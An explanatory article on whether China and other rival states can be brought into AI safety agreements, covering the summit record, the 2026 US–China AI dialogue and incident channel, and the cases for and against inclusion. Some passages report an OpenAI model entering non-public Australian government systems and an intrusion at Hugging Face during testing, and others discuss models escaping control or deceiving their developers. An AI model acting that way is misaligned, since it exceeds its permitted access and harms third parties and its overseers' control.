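# Including China and other rival states in AI safety agreements

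## What has been agreed between states on AI safety, and what have China and the United States joined?

An AI safety agreement is any commitment between states that aims to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), from a joint declaration to a binding limit on what a country's laboratories may build. States began to make such commitments in 2023, and most of the disputes since then have been about who takes part. A commitment restrains only the states that join it. A state that could build the most capable AI but does not join (an outsider) remains free to act, and may gain an advantage as the members slow down. The members could then lose their position and still face the original danger from a system built by an outsider.

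The worry mainly concerns the United States and China, the two countries whose companies lead in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest models now available to the public. The developers closest behind them are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and the best models that anyone can download and run also come from China. No other country has companies at either level. An agreement without one of these two states therefore lacks either the leader (the state with the most capable AI) or the follower (the state best placed to overtake it). Each government suspects that the other would take advantage of being outside an agreement.

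### Four kinds of commitment

Commitments on AI fall into four kinds, which differ in how much they would restrain a government that kept them.

A declaration is a text in which governments record a shared concern or principle. It requires almost nothing of them, and a breach would be very hard to prove. Declarations may still be useful, because a government that has acknowledged a danger in writing will find it harder to deny later.

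Governments that set up a warning channel promise to tell each other when something goes wrong, and they name the people who will make and take the call. The channel is meant to keep an accident from turning into a conflict, and it does not stop any laboratory from building AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects American–Chinese talks on military AI, at best, to keep AI from setting off a crisis and to help leaders halt a slide into conflict (CNAS 2026).

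States go further when they adopt shared testing or standards, examining models by common methods or agreeing on what a developer must check before releasing one. The risks begin at this stage, because test results reveal what a government knows about its own companies' systems, and a tester who learns how a model fails may also learn how to attack it.

Limits on developing or using AI restrain states most. A limit on use forbids a particular application, such as letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A limit on development restricts what anyone may build at all, for instance through a cap on the computing power used to train a model, or a pause, which is an agreed halt to developing more capable AI for a set time or until set conditions are met. Rival states that keep humans in charge of their missiles can still race each other in everything else, whereas a limit on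 development affects the race itself.

This ranking is based on what each commitment promises, regardless of whether it is legally binding. Two presidents can declare a limit on use in one sentence of a press statement, and a treaty can consist mostly of principles.

Participation means joining an agreement, and compliance means doing what was promised after joining. A state that refuses to join needs a reason to change its mind, such as a benefit or a penalty. If a state has joined but may be cheating, the other parties need verification, the means by which they check each other's compliance. The record so far is almost entirely about participation, because most of the promises are too general for anyone to prove that a state has broken them.

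Governments can also participate to different degrees. A government can send a delegation and sign nothing. It can let a United Nations resolution pass without calling for a vote, which commits it to less than signing an agreement would. It can sign a treaty but never ratify it, in which case most of the treaty's obligations do not apply to it.

### The record since 2023

The table covers the main texts agreed between states and the two bilateral understandings that the American and Chinese leaders reached in autumn 2026. REAIM is a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible AI in the military domain.

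| Date | Commitment | Kind | United States | China | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Declaration | Signed | Signed | No |
| Mar 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Declaration | Proposed it | Joined the consensus | No |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Declaration | Signed | Attended, did not sign | No |
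| July 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on building AI capacity | Declaration | Joined the consensus | Proposed it | No |
| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Standards | Signed | Outside | Yes, for states that ratify |
| Sept 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | Declaration | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No |
| Nov 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Limit on use | Affirmed | Affirmed | No |
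| Nov 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Shared testing | Founding member | Outside | No |
| Feb 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declaration | Refused | Signed | No |
| Aug 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Declaration, with a new expert body | Did not force a vote; voted against the panel's members in Feb 2026 | Joined the consensus | No |
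| Feb 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | Declaration | Declined | Declined | No |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Sept 2026 | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | Warning channel | Agreed | Agreed | No |
| Nov 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military decisions | Limit on use | Announced it | Not in the official readout | No published text |
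| Nov 2026 | UN decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons | Preparation for a limit on use | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | Undecided |

Britain convened the first summit on the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised little beyond further research and discussion, but the declaration deals more directly with frontier AI than any other summit text that both China and the United States have signed.

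This unity lasted about six months. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. A Chinese delegation took part in the ministers' session, but China did not sign. The Chinese company Zhipu AI did join fifteen other developers in making voluntary safety pledges, which are not in the table because they are commitments by firms.

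China also does not belong to the only standing arrangement for shared testing, a network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have since run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. Of the arrangements in the table, the network comes closest to practical cooperation on the safety of frontier models, but it includes only the United States of the two states that build the strongest models.

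China and the United States reversed roles at the Paris summit in February 2025. China signed the summit's statement with about sixty others, while the United States and Britain refused. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation. A year later, in New Delhi, the Trump administration endorsed a declaration together with China and more than eighty other countries. That declaration is voluntary and mostly about access to AI and its economic benefits, so it required much less of an administration that dislikes regulation.

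A state can decline to endorse a longer agreement on military AI and still accept one of its principles. At the 2024 REAIM summit, about sixty states, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint that called for, among other things, human control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included that statement in their official summaries of the meeting. At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the outcome, but the United States and China did not.

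States appear to agree more at the United Nations, partly because the General Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI and then a Chinese one, both without a vote. There was less agreement when the Assembly began to create institutions. It established an independent scientific panel on AI in August 2025. When it voted on the panel's forty members the following February, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

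Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are the subject of separate negotiations in Geneva. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments there agreed to begin developing international rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Because the forum works by consensus, the decision required both China and the United States to accept the mandate to draft rules, but either could still block the resulting text.

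The Council of Europe's convention is the only legally binding text in the table. It obliges the parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not cover national security. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024, though the United States would still have to ratify it. China took no part in the negotiations.

### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

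Before 2026, the two governments had held one formal meeting on AI safety. Officials from Biden's National Security Council and State Department met a delegation led by the Chinese foreign ministry in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint text and held no second round while Biden was in office.

The matter came up again when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos, could pose a worldwide cyber risk, and American officials now thought it essential to have a channel to China. China had suggested a formal dialogue led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice finance minister Liao Min, according to a source quoted in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Expectations were low because neither ministry specialises in AI.

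Accounts of what the leaders then agreed differ. Trump described only a discussion. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* quotes him telling reporters on the flight home, "We talked about possibly working together for guardrails", and reports that when asked which guardrails, he said the standard ones. The specialists gathered by Stanford's DigiChina project for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* also saw no more than discussion. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society listed an AI safety protocol among the things still being discussed, and the sociologist Junmin Wang found no major breakthrough on science and technology. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more positive, but credited the meeting only with helping to move AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

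By July officials and reporters were using firmer language. *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed in May to launch talks between their governments. On 24 July the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian offered to implement the "important consensus" the leaders had reached on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026). These accounts are consistent if the leaders agreed in Beijing to hold talks but settled nothing about their content. The vagueness was not limited to AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' readouts of the whole summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity" in which both claimed stability but meant different things by it.

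The talks began in New York on 20 September, four days before the leaders were due to meet again. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also present. Most of the agenda was trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024, outside that mechanism. A Chinese-language report of the same briefing, CCTV News' *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, names He and Bessent as the two leads on AI. A vice-premier ranks well above the vice minister whom Beijing had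 first suggested. But AI is now part of a trade negotiation, so either side could make progress on AI wait for progress on tariffs.

Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, produced the terms that both governments acknowledge. The seventh of the eight points in the official Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), concerns AI. The two sides will set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next session in November, and establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, presented both governments' statements together and described the summit as lacking major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the working-level arrangements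 were important.

The American version is the same in substance but uses different terms. According to the summary in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and recorded that the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses only the ordinary term for artificial intelligence, as does Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference may be harmless, since Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for the technology in general, but it would matter if an official argued that an accident with a less capable model was not an "SI incident".

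Neither government treated the deal as a limit on AI development. In September, Trump also voiced reluctance to add new guardrails because he feared losing the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When reporters in Beijing asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel and is also willing to keep up exchanges with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

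In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington expected of the next round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises the plan as sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release. This exchange would be a first step from warnings towards shared testing, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not list it.

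Trump and Xi held their third meeting of that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Three accounts of what the leaders said about AI have since come out, and they differ.

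The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout presents this as Xi's proposal, records no agreement on it, and does not mention military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

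Bessent gave the most specific account a day later, in an interview with CNBC. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he listed as one of the trip's major achievements an agreement that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he referred only to major operations, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

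The two formulas differ greatly in scope. A requirement that humans take part in any military decision would cover a drone choosing between two vehicles, a case states have argued over in Geneva for more than a decade. A rule about launching major operations would not cover that drone, and probably describes what both armed forces already do. "Involved" is also a weak word, since it applies even to an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets. In 2024 Biden and Xi chose a narrower subject and a stronger term, human control, and both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding is nominally broader, but there is no written text. The only source for it is one American minister, whose account the Chinese readout neither contradicts nor confirms. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed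 to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for the session, and the Chinese readout of the meeting does not mention one. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, appeared in Caixin on 24 November with a caption that still described the next round as set for November. Bessent and He may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without calling it a session, but neither government has published a result of any such discussion. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

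### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most concrete thing China and the United States have agreed on, but they have published no rules for any of the steps in sending or answering an alert. Someone at a laboratory or agency in one country would have to notice that a model had done something dangerous. An official would then have to judge the event serious enough to report, reach the right counterpart and decide how much to reveal. The counterpart would have to tell an accident from an attack, and then respond.

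The Chinese side seems well aware of the gaps. In early October Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account with ties to the state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up the specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* describes these problems. The two sides would need a common scale of risks, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. They would also need to settle which events a party must report, how soon and with what information, and what happens when a party fails to report. The commentary insists that the mechanism cannot remain a verbal promise.

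Shortly before Shenzhen, EconoTimes found the same gaps on the American side, where no public statement specified who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either government should do after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could misread a technical event in the other as an attack. A channel without a threshold for reporting might even add to that danger, because a government that hears nothing over the hotline during a strange cyber event may conclude that the other side intended it.

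An incident from June 2026 shows how hard it is to decide which incidents call for use of the channel. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. An American system had entered a foreign government's computers without anyone intending an attack, which is close to the case the channel's designers seem to have in mind. But the damage was apparently slight, and the computers belonged to a third country. The published terms don't make clear whether the United States would have to call China about such an incident.

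Compliance has come up in the talks so far only in the question of what happens after a failure to report. Both governments would have reasons not to report an accident, because a report reveals what a laboratory is working on and where its safeguards are weak to the rival with the most use for that knowledge. The negotiators might postpone this problem by starting with information that isn't sensitive. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation could begin with limited technical information of this kind, but warned that distrust could delay even that.

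Some American analysts want the dialogue to lead to restrictions on AI development itself. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo envisions a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, such as on AI in cyber operations and on military escalation. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects both as aims for the next phase. It argues that McGuire's plan would treat the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and that even Triolo's is more than one can reasonably hope for.

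The table makes the Brookings judgement look realistic. China refused to sign the Seoul statement and the 2024 military blueprint, both of which the United States signed, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which China signed. Both have joined general declarations and a channel without working rules, and the only limits both have accepted are promises about the use of AI in war. No commitment that both have joined limits the development of frontier AI. Neither government has yet had to give up any part of its position in the AI race for an agreement, so their signatures so far are a poor guide to what they would do if an agreement required it.

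## Why is it argued that every leading AI power must be included?

People who want stricter commitments than those China and the United States have joined so far usually also argue that every leading AI power must take part. Their five main reasons don't all support the same conclusion. For example, a reason that a pause must include China may not be a reason for the United States to wait for China before testing its own models.

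### Dangers from abroad

The most direct argument is that the worst AI accidents would spread beyond the country that caused them. An engineered virus spreads wherever people travel, and a system that has escaped its developers may copy itself onto computers abroad. A state could test every model it builds and still be harmed by one that another state neglected to test. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, Singer (2024) argues that nobody wants a powerful model to lie to its developers or give terrorists an easy route to a bioweapon, whoever builds it.

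AI tests have already affected organizations that had no part in them, though the incidents were far less serious than a pandemic. In June 2026, an OpenAI model got into an Australian government service. Fortune (2026) describes another incident, in which OpenAI's internal testing led to an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

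*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that the least cautious developer may settle the outcome for everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that three careful developers each run a 2 per cent risk of losing control of a system, that a fourth runs a 20 per cent risk, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them loses control is about 25 per cent. If the three careful developers eliminate their own risk entirely, it falls only to 20 per cent. If the fourth becomes as careful as the others, it falls to about 8 per cent. An agreement among only the three careful developers would therefore leave most of the danger in place. The fourth developer could be in any country, and a Chinese official could point out that both incidents above involved an American company.

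Rendall and colleagues partly accept the objection that governments have every reason to prevent a disaster that would also strike their own populations, with or without an agreement. No state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so a state that solves a safety problem has reason to share the solution. In the 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But governments that share an interest in avoiding an accident may still be unwilling to slow down enough to avoid it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. Without an agreement, governments therefore have good reason to adopt safety methods that require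 little sacrifice, but much less reason to accept restraint that slows them down.

Another argument is that if several developers are close to the same capability, a state that holds back changes only who gets there first, and when. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) draws the strictest conclusion from this, that a halt must extend to all countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and if only the United States and China paused, somebody else might catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

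Delay can still be useful, though. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead making its own systems safe. It could do this without a rival's agreement. He added that if the two sides are evenly matched, neither has this time to spare, because each has to worry both that its rival's AI is unsafe and that the rival will use it to dominate.

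In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he could not see how to persuade them otherwise. He has since become slightly more willing to try for an agreement. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that he would support a verifiable global freeze that includes China. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", and thought that a global pause could give safety researchers at least another year or two. Amodei has an obvious interest in avoiding a pause that stops his company while letting its Chinese competitors continue. But Scher and colleagues, who want his company to stop, also think that a pause without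 China would fail.

Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing the United States to superintelligence. They see little public sign of it and trace the claim mostly to American sources. If they are right, an American slowdown would carry less risk than Washington assumes. But a country that is behind can catch up without racing if it keeps developing AI while the leader slows down, and influential people in China intend to keep going. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, rejected American calls for a slowdown, saying "Development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

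### Pressure on companies and governments

Some advocates expect work, talent and investment to move to whichever country stays outside an agreement, but the evidence for this is thin. McBride and Thierer (2025) point out in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that numerous AI companies have refused to release their models to consumers in the European Union, which regulates technology more strictly than America does. However, a company that withholds a product gives up customers without moving its laboratory.

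There is better evidence that expertise can move between rivals. Microsoft set up a research institution in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded a leading Chinese AI company, and in 2015 a team at the institution introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) recounts this history and explains that American firms set up such ventures to enter the Chinese market and hire local talent. The firms were not fleeing safety rules, and a laboratory that did want to flee to China would also face American export controls on the most advanced chips.

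The argument is stronger for openly released models, the best of which are already Chinese. If an agreement's members restricted only their own companies, people in those countries could still download a dangerous model that an outsider had released. China's participation would help only if the agreement covered open releases, and even then nobody could recall copies that had already been downloaded.

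Another argument, from domestic politics, is that a government will not restrain its own companies for long while a rival's companies are free. After Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). President Trump also treats leadership in AI as a contest with China and wants minimal regulation (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). The same reasoning applies to companies. The experts cited by Fortune thought that no single company could credibly slow down alone, since it would risk losing ground to less careful competitors.

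Governments do regulate their companies without waiting for rivals. By January 2025 China had three sets of rules on AI systems, all of which required companies to report certain incidents, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Reporting incidents barely slows a company, so these rules are weak evidence of what a government would do if restraint put its companies at a serious disadvantage. Politicians also may not always mean what they say about the rival. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that it could not risk losing any ground would be unlikely to let its competitor buy the hardware. China may sometimes be an excuse for not regulating, but an agreement that bound Chinese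 companies would remove that excuse.

### A part in writing the rules

The last argument for inclusion is that states have less reason to follow rules they had no part in writing. This argument matters most for verification. Bucknall and colleagues expect rivals to trust a checking method more, and so be more likely to use it, if they have developed it together. RAND draws a similar lesson from the permissive action links. Earlier contact between experts helped the United States share the technology with the Soviet Union, while the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured it there too.

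Britain tested this idea by inviting China to the summit at Bletchley Park. Singer calls the decision politically challenging but correct, and notes that China's leaders have repeatedly praised the summit since. However, China did not sign at the next summit, in Seoul.

A state that helps write the rules can also shape them to its own advantage. Under world trade law, countries are supposed to use international standards in place of domestic ones. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese participants were largely responsible for pushing some standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and Chinese authorities can cite trade law to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies. They consider such misuse the exception, and the most influential standards bodies still work well.

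### The case against insisting on inclusion

Many sceptics accept that a rival's participation would be useful and doubt that it is worth the price.

One drawback of including rival states is a vaguer agreement, because the text has to satisfy signatories with different aims. McBride and Thierer argue that people even within one country disagree about what a well-aligned AI (one that acts on the right values) would look like, and that governments with opposed political systems are far less likely to agree. The New Delhi Declaration supports their argument, since the United States and China both endorsed it and it requires little of either. But McBride and Thierer also find the Council of Europe's convention full of aspirational principles, so leaving China out was evidently not enough to make the text precise.

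Contact may also leak technology. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks. Joint safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, or it may help the rival in particular. It may also expose secrets about things other than AI. For example, researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's infrastructure to estimate what an AI cyberattack would do to it. Finally, joint research may let a hostile partner plant a backdoor in a shared tool.

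RAND gives examples of how safety work can strengthen a competitor. A test that measures how well a model assists cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to assist them. Research into the inner workings of models, meant to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips. Better safety can even encourage risk-taking. American officials declined to share permissive action links with Pakistan because they feared it would then keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

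These risks vary a good deal by subject. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification research and common protocols than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluation of models. RAND likewise prefers reporting incidents and defining red lines to technical exchange. On this reasoning, the American–Chinese incident channel is a safer start than Bessent's proposed exchange on testing methods. That exchange would be less risky if it covered only procedure, such as when a developer must test and which results it must report, and not the tests themselves.

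Talks can also give America information about China. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, defended the talks as a way to see where China is going with AI, where it has failed and which vulnerabilities America might exploit. This is a good reason for America to attend, but Chinese negotiators aware of it would have good reason to disclose very little.

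Each side also suspects that the other wants an agreement in order to slow it down. McBride and Thierer predict that other nations would use any new limits on American AI to catch up or overtake, and that authoritarian states would never consider themselves bound. In Qi's article for the state-run Global Times, Chinese experts say that the Americans who want to slow AI down and those who refuse have the same aim of containing China. Amodei's forecast is unlikely to reassure them, since he thinks a global pause is less realistic than a slowdown in which democracies constrain China through export controls and security measures. He expects China to limit its own AI in that scenario because the technology threatens the Communist Party's rule. This mutual suspicion is a strong reason to refuse limits that nobody can check, but a weak reason to refuse talks. McBride and Thierer call dialogue wise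 and object only to formally binding constraints.

Some sceptics would rather stay ahead than bargain. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and can then shape the rules and norms that govern it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities would make up the lead, how a small advantage in models would turn into military dominance, and how China would react to an overwhelming advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that a plan to win first and negotiate afterwards assumes that China would not start a preventive war in the meantime, and that the winner would then care enough about safety to insist on it.

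Countries and companies can also take some useful measures without their rivals' participation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people can misuse a model, or lose control of it, depends heavily on how its developer trains, tests and safeguards it. A government can therefore reduce the danger from its own country's models whatever other countries do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes his proposal for American law to require testing and let the government block dangerous releases. Anthropic has also decided on its own to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successor.

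Guarding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is even more clearly worth doing even if no other country does it. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so guarding them matters most when a rival is hostile and outside any agreement.

### How far each commitment depends on the rival

The disagreement narrows when one asks how useful each kind of commitment would be if the rival stayed out. The table orders commitments from least to most dependent on the rival's participation. It divides limits into limits on use and a pause because the two differ so much in this respect.

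| Commitment | What remains of it if the rival stays out | Dependence on the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Testing rules and security standards | Almost everything, as far as the members' own models are concerned | Low |
| Declaration | A public record of what the members believe, with no sign that the rival agrees | Fairly low |
| Limit on use | Protection against the members' own errors, sometimes at a military cost | Medium |
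| Warning channel | Nothing, but the members have lost almost nothing either | High |
| Pause | A delay until the rival catches up, perhaps at the cost of the lead | Highest |

Limits on use are in the middle because some depend more than others on rivals accepting them too. Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons makes a country safer from its own malfunctioning software whatever its enemy does, but a country that makes its drones wait for human approval may lose a battle to one that doesn't.

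A pause depends on the rival's participation even more than a warning channel does, although a channel needs both governments by definition. This is because a government that pauses alone may give up its lead for nothing, whereas one that sets up a hotline nobody answers is no worse off than before. Four of the five arguments for inclusion are therefore strongest for a pause and give little reason to delay testing rules. The exception is the argument about writing the rules, which also applies to testing if the members hope that China will one day adopt their methods.

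### Which other states matter

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Which of these countries an agreement must include depends on what its members commit to do, but it doesn't need all 37.

Including Russia matters most for limits on military use. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation may appeal most to weaker powers that are losing ground. A promise between Washington and Beijing to keep humans in control does not reduce that appeal. Russia, like China and the United States, can also block any text on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

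The European Union has more influence over testing rules than Russia, even though it has no frontier AI company, because foreign developers must meet its requirements to sell to European customers. Warning channels concern any country whose computers an escaped model might enter, as one did in Australia.

A pause needs to include the most states. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025), outside monitored facilities. States that host large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, would have to admit inspectors, because otherwise a company could train its model there. Scher and colleagues expect that China and the United States together could bring in nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions if necessary.

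Cooperation from the countries that make chips and chip equipment can partly replace a rival's consent. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the most important machines for making them come from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. If these countries joined a pause and China did not, they could still slow China down by refusing to supply it. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so this would not work indefinitely.

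## How long is the American lead, and how much of it would a pause cost?

A government considering a pause on its own wants to know the catch-up time, which is how long it could stop before its rival drew level. Nobody can measure this, because no leading country has ever stopped. Researchers can measure the lead, which is how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. A six-month lead does not mean that a pause could safely last six months, because catch-up time depends mostly on how much of the follower's progress comes from the leader.

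### Estimates of the lead

Most estimates for 2026 put the American lead between four and eight months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into one score and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same score. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 model and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. The gap looks smaller in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June, matched an American model from December in overall capability and one from February in cyber skills.

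In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, concluded that China had not caught up, but got very different numbers from two popular indexes. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate, based on judgement, that the lead is four to eight months. The economist Gan (2026) uses that range in *Agreements Have a Clock* to model what happens when a leader pauses.

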